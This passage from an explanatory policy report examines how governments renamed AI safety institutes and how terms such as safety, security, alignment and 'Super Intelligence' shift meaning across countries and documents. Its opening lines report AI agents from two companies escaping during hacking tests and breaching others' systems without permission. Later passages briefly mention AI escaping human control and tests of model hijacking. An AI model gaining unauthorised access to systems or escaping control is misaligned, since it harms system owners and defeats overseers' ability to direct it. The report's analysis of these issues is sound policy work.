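A simpler trigger would be a model gaining access to someone else's system without permission, whatever the reason. The incidents both companies disclosed would qualify. Investigators can usually establish access from logs within days, but OpenAI took more than five weeks after connecting its agents to the breach to publish its full account of why they did it.

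## Governments rename their AI safety institutes

From 2023, several governments set up AI safety institutes to test the most capable models. The tests include the hacking skills that OpenAI and Anthropic were measuring when their agents escaped. Between February 2025 and May 2026, two of these institutes, their international network and a research consortium dropped "safety" from their names.

| Date | Old name | New name |
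|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2025 | UK AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute |
| 3 June 2025 | US AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| December 2025 | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science |
| 29 May 2026 | AI Safety Institute Consortium | NIST AI Consortium |

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the first renaming at the Munich Security Conference. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflects a focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

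The American reasons were more openly political. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He wanted CAISI, which stays within NIST, to be the industry's main contact in government.

The network has ten members, including the EU, Kenya and Japan. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the network's new name to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. NIST (2026) changed the consortium's title and revised the scope of its research through a notice in the Federal Register, citing a 2020 law on AI, an executive order from January 2025 and the White House's AI Action Plan.

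### The work under the old and new names

| Body | Under the old name | Under the new name |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Tests for dangerous abilities, effects on society, weak safeguards and loss of control | Weapons, cyberattacks and crime, plus research on alignment and some on society |
| US institute | Draft guidance on preventing misuse, and tests of models before release | Tests for national security risks, and assessments of foreign models |
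| Network | Joint research, testing and guidance on AI safety | The science of measuring and evaluating advanced AI |
| Consortium | Groups on generative AI risks, synthetic content, capability tests, red-teaming, and safety and security | Six groups, mostly on measurement, evaluation and documentation |

The UK institute's work fits its new name least well. In July 2025, five months after the change, it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. The topics range from complexity theory to cognitive science. This research falls outside "security" if the word means defence against hackers and criminals, because a misaligned model can cause trouble without any attacker.

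Ten days after his Munich speech, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. The Munich announcement had mentioned only misuse. He took the point from the *International AI Safety Report*, which has kept "safety" in its title although its secretariat is in the renamed institute.

The institute also continued to study AI's effects on society. In December 2025, its researchers and their academic partners published an experiment in *Science*, with nearly 77,000 participants, on how well chatbots change people's political opinions. The experiment was not about bias, weapons or crime.

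In March 2025, *Wired* reported that NIST had sent consortium members a revised agreement that left out earlier references to AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness. The new agreement asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". The consortium kept "Safety" in its name for another 14 months.

NIST has also gradually changed its stated purpose for the consortium's measurements. In its 2023 founding notice, NIST wanted them to promote trustworthy AI and its responsible use. By May 2026, the purpose was simply the development and use of AI. On a page that NIST updated in October, the purpose is "the development of super intelligence (SI)". According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, members' agreement with NIST limits their public statements about the work to a fixed text that mentions "innovative and secure" AI.

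One of the six new groups, Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations, still has "bias" in its name. NIST says the group is meant to make language models reliable enough for intelligence analysis by dealing with misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, bad reasoning and attacks. That list leaves out discrimination against job applicants or patients but includes misinformation, even though the White House told NIST to remove that subject from its risk management framework. NIST is also restarting a group on chemical and biological security from the old consortium.

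### A new label or new priorities?

Several people involved have described the changes as mainly in name. Kyle said that the UK institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. MacKenzie welcomed the continuation of the US institute's "core mission under a new name" in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

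Others thought the priorities had changed. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, describes a shift from long-term risk reduction and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competition. In Britain, Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, saw a move away from safety towards national security and was disappointed (UKAuthority, *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*).

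The first group is mostly right about tests of dangerous abilities. The US Department of Commerce assigned CAISI to evaluate risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons through voluntary agreements with developers, which is close to what the old institute did. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) describes a June 2026 order that sets up a voluntary framework for giving the government access to models before release. The administration had dropped the word "safety", and the order's title refers to "innovation and security", but the order expands one of the main activities once associated with safety.

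The second group has the better evidence on bias and harm to society. The UK institute's founding document from 2023 listed effects on society, such as biased outputs, among its areas of testing. Hogarth's claim about the institute's focus may describe what most of the staff did, but not the original mandate. In the United States, the revised consortium agreement is stronger evidence than any change of name because it specified what researchers should work on.

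CAISI also has new kinds of duties. It is supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, which is trade policy rather than testing. A company could reasonably take a complaint about EU testing rules to CAISI.

The network's change of name is harder to judge. The network already worked on evaluation in 2024, when the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* listed research on the risks and capabilities of advanced systems. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes the change as a new focus on the science behind evaluation. To find out whether priorities changed too, someone would have to compare the network's joint tests before and after December 2025. If the later tests dropped a subject such as the performance of safeguards in different languages,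 the word "measurement" in the new name would reflect a change in the network's work.

### What the British critics were arguing about

Part of the British argument over the new name came from reading "security" as "cybersecurity". TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* does this in its headline, although the article also mentions fraud and chemical weapons. According to Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’*, the institute would give up bias, free speech "and the risks of AI" in favour of cybersecurity and crime. That greatly overstates the change, since biological weapons made with the help of AI and misaligned models are both risks of AI.

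Kyle said that the work would continue, meaning tests for weapons and hacking, while many of his critics meant work on social harm when they said that it was being abandoned. They actually disagreed about whether this institute or another part of government should study discriminatory AI. In his letter, Kyle assigned that subject to other programmes in his department, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge. Under that arrangement, a British hospital would look there for advice if the X-ray classifier found fewer pneumonias in women. The critics' best reply is that a small innovation programme doesn't have the institute's staff or its access to unreleased models.

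A second misunderstanding concerned the armed forces. The institute had announced a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science organisation, which Kyle described as a way to assess what advanced AI could help people do. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, took the partnership as a sign that the government was turning to frontier AI for defence, and its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* warned that these models have weaknesses that hackers can exploit. Kyle was talking about protecting the country from people who misuse AI, while AI Now was concerned about flaws in AI that the state itself uses. The renaming didn't settle the main question of whether the armed forces should rely on such models and who tests them first.

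Lutnick's use of the words "censorship" and "regulations" was confusing. The old US institute couldn't regulate anybody, since its guidance was voluntary and it tested models by agreement with their developers. His complaint makes more sense as an objection to government advice about misinformation and discriminatory outputs. People who defended the institute were usually thinking of its tests for weapons risks, which Lutnick kept.

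### When a language has one word for safety and security

The British renaming is hard to translate. German uses *Sicherheit* for both safety and security, so *KI-Sicherheitsinstitut* is a natural translation of both the old name and the new one. The Chinese word *anquan* also covers both meanings. To convey the change, a journalist writing in either language has to choose a narrower term, add an explanation or keep the English names.

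German engineers distinguish safety from security by using longer terms, such as *funktionale Sicherheit* (functional safety) and *Informationssicherheit* (information security). *Sicherheit* alone can mean either. If a manager at the X-ray company's German office asks for proof of the product's *Sicherheit*, one engineer may bring the risk file on missed pneumonias and another the results of a simulated break-in, and both will have answered the question. The German text of the AI Act uses *Sicherheit* for the safety that the Act protects, alongside health and fundamental rights, and *Cybersicherheit* for Article 15's duty to resist attacks.

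In Chinese policy, *anquan* also covers political control of content. A national standards committee published China's *AI Safety Governance Framework* in 2024 and revised it as version 2.0 in September 2025. The framework covers illegal or false content, data leaks, cyberattacks, and the possibility that AI could escape human control. An English reader would probably class these as content moderation, privacy, security and alignment. The committee's English name contains "Cybersecurity", and the Chinese term for cybersecurity also includes *anquan*.

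Even "loss of control" has a second meaning in version 2.0. One of the risks it lists is losing control over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, that is, of such knowledge reaching people who shouldn't have it. In the EU Code of Practice, that would be a weapons risk, and loss of control would mean that people can no longer direct a model or shut it down. A diplomat who found the term in both documents could easily overestimate how much they agree.

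The effect is larger in China's rules for chatbots and other generative AI services. The same committee issued basic *anquan* requirements for these services in February 2024. CSET translated the word as "safety", but the official English title of the national standard that followed in 2025 uses "security". The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the political system, and the others include discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of people's rights.

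A provider must ask its model at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5 percent of a set it should answer. The 5 percent limit stops a provider from passing with a model that refuses to discuss anything sensitive.

When a Chinese model meets China's national safety requirements, the result is mainly evidence about which topics the model will discuss and what it says about them. If its maker advertises in English that it has "met national safety requirements", a European buyer might think the maker tested whether the model deceives its users or resists being switched off. An American who reports that a Chinese model "fails on safety" should specify whether it gave instructions for a weapon or criticised the government, because both would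 count as failures in China but most Americans would count only the first.

Political content is not entirely separate from security in English usage either. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The evaluation measured how easily an attacker could hijack the models and how often they repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. The second test examines political content, as the Chinese requirements do, but CAISI publishes findings and has no power to keep a model off the market.

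### Aligned with what?

"Alignment" always needs two things that are supposed to match, and policy documents vary both:

| Document | What should match, or is tested for a match | With what |
|---|---|---|
| Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon | A model's behaviour | Its developer's intentions |
| NIST's presentation on Chinese models | A model's answers | Chinese Communist Party talking points |
| The network's 2024 mission statement | Countries' research, testing and guidance | Each other's |
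| Recital 27 of the EU AI Act | The design of AI | The EU's fundamental rights charter and founding values |

Law firms also use "alignment" to describe how well a state's AI laws agree with federal policy. Miller Johnson's *New Executive Order Promotes Minimally Burdensome Federal Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* explains that, under an order from December 2025, federal agencies may consider this alignment when they award grants. A state could be well aligned in this sense without having any rules about misaligned models.

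The American policy on ideological neutrality comes closest to the researchers' meaning, and sometimes conflicts with it. In July 2025, President Trump signed an order against what it called "woke AI", one of three described in HSToday's *Trump Signs Trio of AI-Focused Executive Orders*. The order requires agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, and bars their developers from intentionally encoding partisan judgements in the outputs.

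If a developer trains a model to favour one party's health policy and the model does so reliably, an alignment researcher would say that it matches its developer's intentions, but a federal agency shouldn't buy it. If another model picks up the same slant from its training text, against its developer's wishes, it is misaligned with its developer. The ban on intentional encoding doesn't cover this second model, although the general demand for neutrality might. So a company can't use an ordinary alignment assessment, which may concern cheating and overreach, as proof of neutrality.

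The EU's treaties set out the values that Recital 27 refers to, including democracy, equality and the rule of law, so a developer can't satisfy the recital by choosing its own. But the recital isn't binding, and it gives no method for measuring whether a design is in line with those values.

A dispute about the word "truthful" shows how much these choices can matter. The December 2025 order objected to a 2024 Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination on the grounds that it might force AI models to produce false results. Hiring software, for example, might predict which applicants a company's managers would promote. If those managers have long passed over women, an accurate prediction will rank women lower. For the White House, changing the ranking would make the output less truthful. Supporters of a law like Colorado's can reply that rejecting an applicant is a decision, and decisions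 aren't true or false. Without the word "truthful", the two sides still disagree about whether an employer may act on an accurate prediction when doing so disadvantages a protected group. Lawyers have long argued about this in discrimination law, and measuring the model better won't resolve it.

### The order to say "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI (White House, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 2026). He had suggested the name at the United Nations a week earlier and then held an online poll, in which about 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence" (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, 2026).

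The order applies to letters, websites, reports and policy documents. According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), it leaves existing laws, regulations, contracts and grants unchanged and gives SI the definition that a 2020 law gave to AI. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. Federal agencies' term for the X-ray classifier is therefore now Super Intelligence, including for the version that gets 97 percent of images wrong under attack, because the definition does not depend on accuracy.

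When Trump first proposed the term, Croxton (2026) pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'* that it already had a meaning. Researchers use "superintelligence", usually as one word, for a system that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field. Six days before the order, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning superintelligence, which Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes as one type of AI. The order defines the term so broadly that, under its definition, their ban would also cover spam filters.

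*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found both "superintelligence" and "artificial intelligence" in use in December. The State Department calls one project its flagship effort on Super Intelligence, then writes "AI" four times further down the same page. California's governor has told state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". A company looking for rules on its product in American guidance should therefore search for both terms.

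Trump calls the new name "much more accurate". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, replied that Congress will use it only for models that are close to superintelligence or have reached it. Trump and Lieu could agree about what every existing model can do and still disagree about the name, because Trump applies it to a whole technology and Lieu only to a level of ability. Trump and Sanders would disagree whatever name they used, because Sanders wants to stop companies from building systems more capable than people.

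The legal definition may still change. The order gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new one for Congress and to consider whether it should replace the definition in the 2020 law. If Congress adopted a definition limited to systems that outperform people, the name would better describe the systems covered. But any federal law that relies on the present definition could then stop covering the X-ray classifier.
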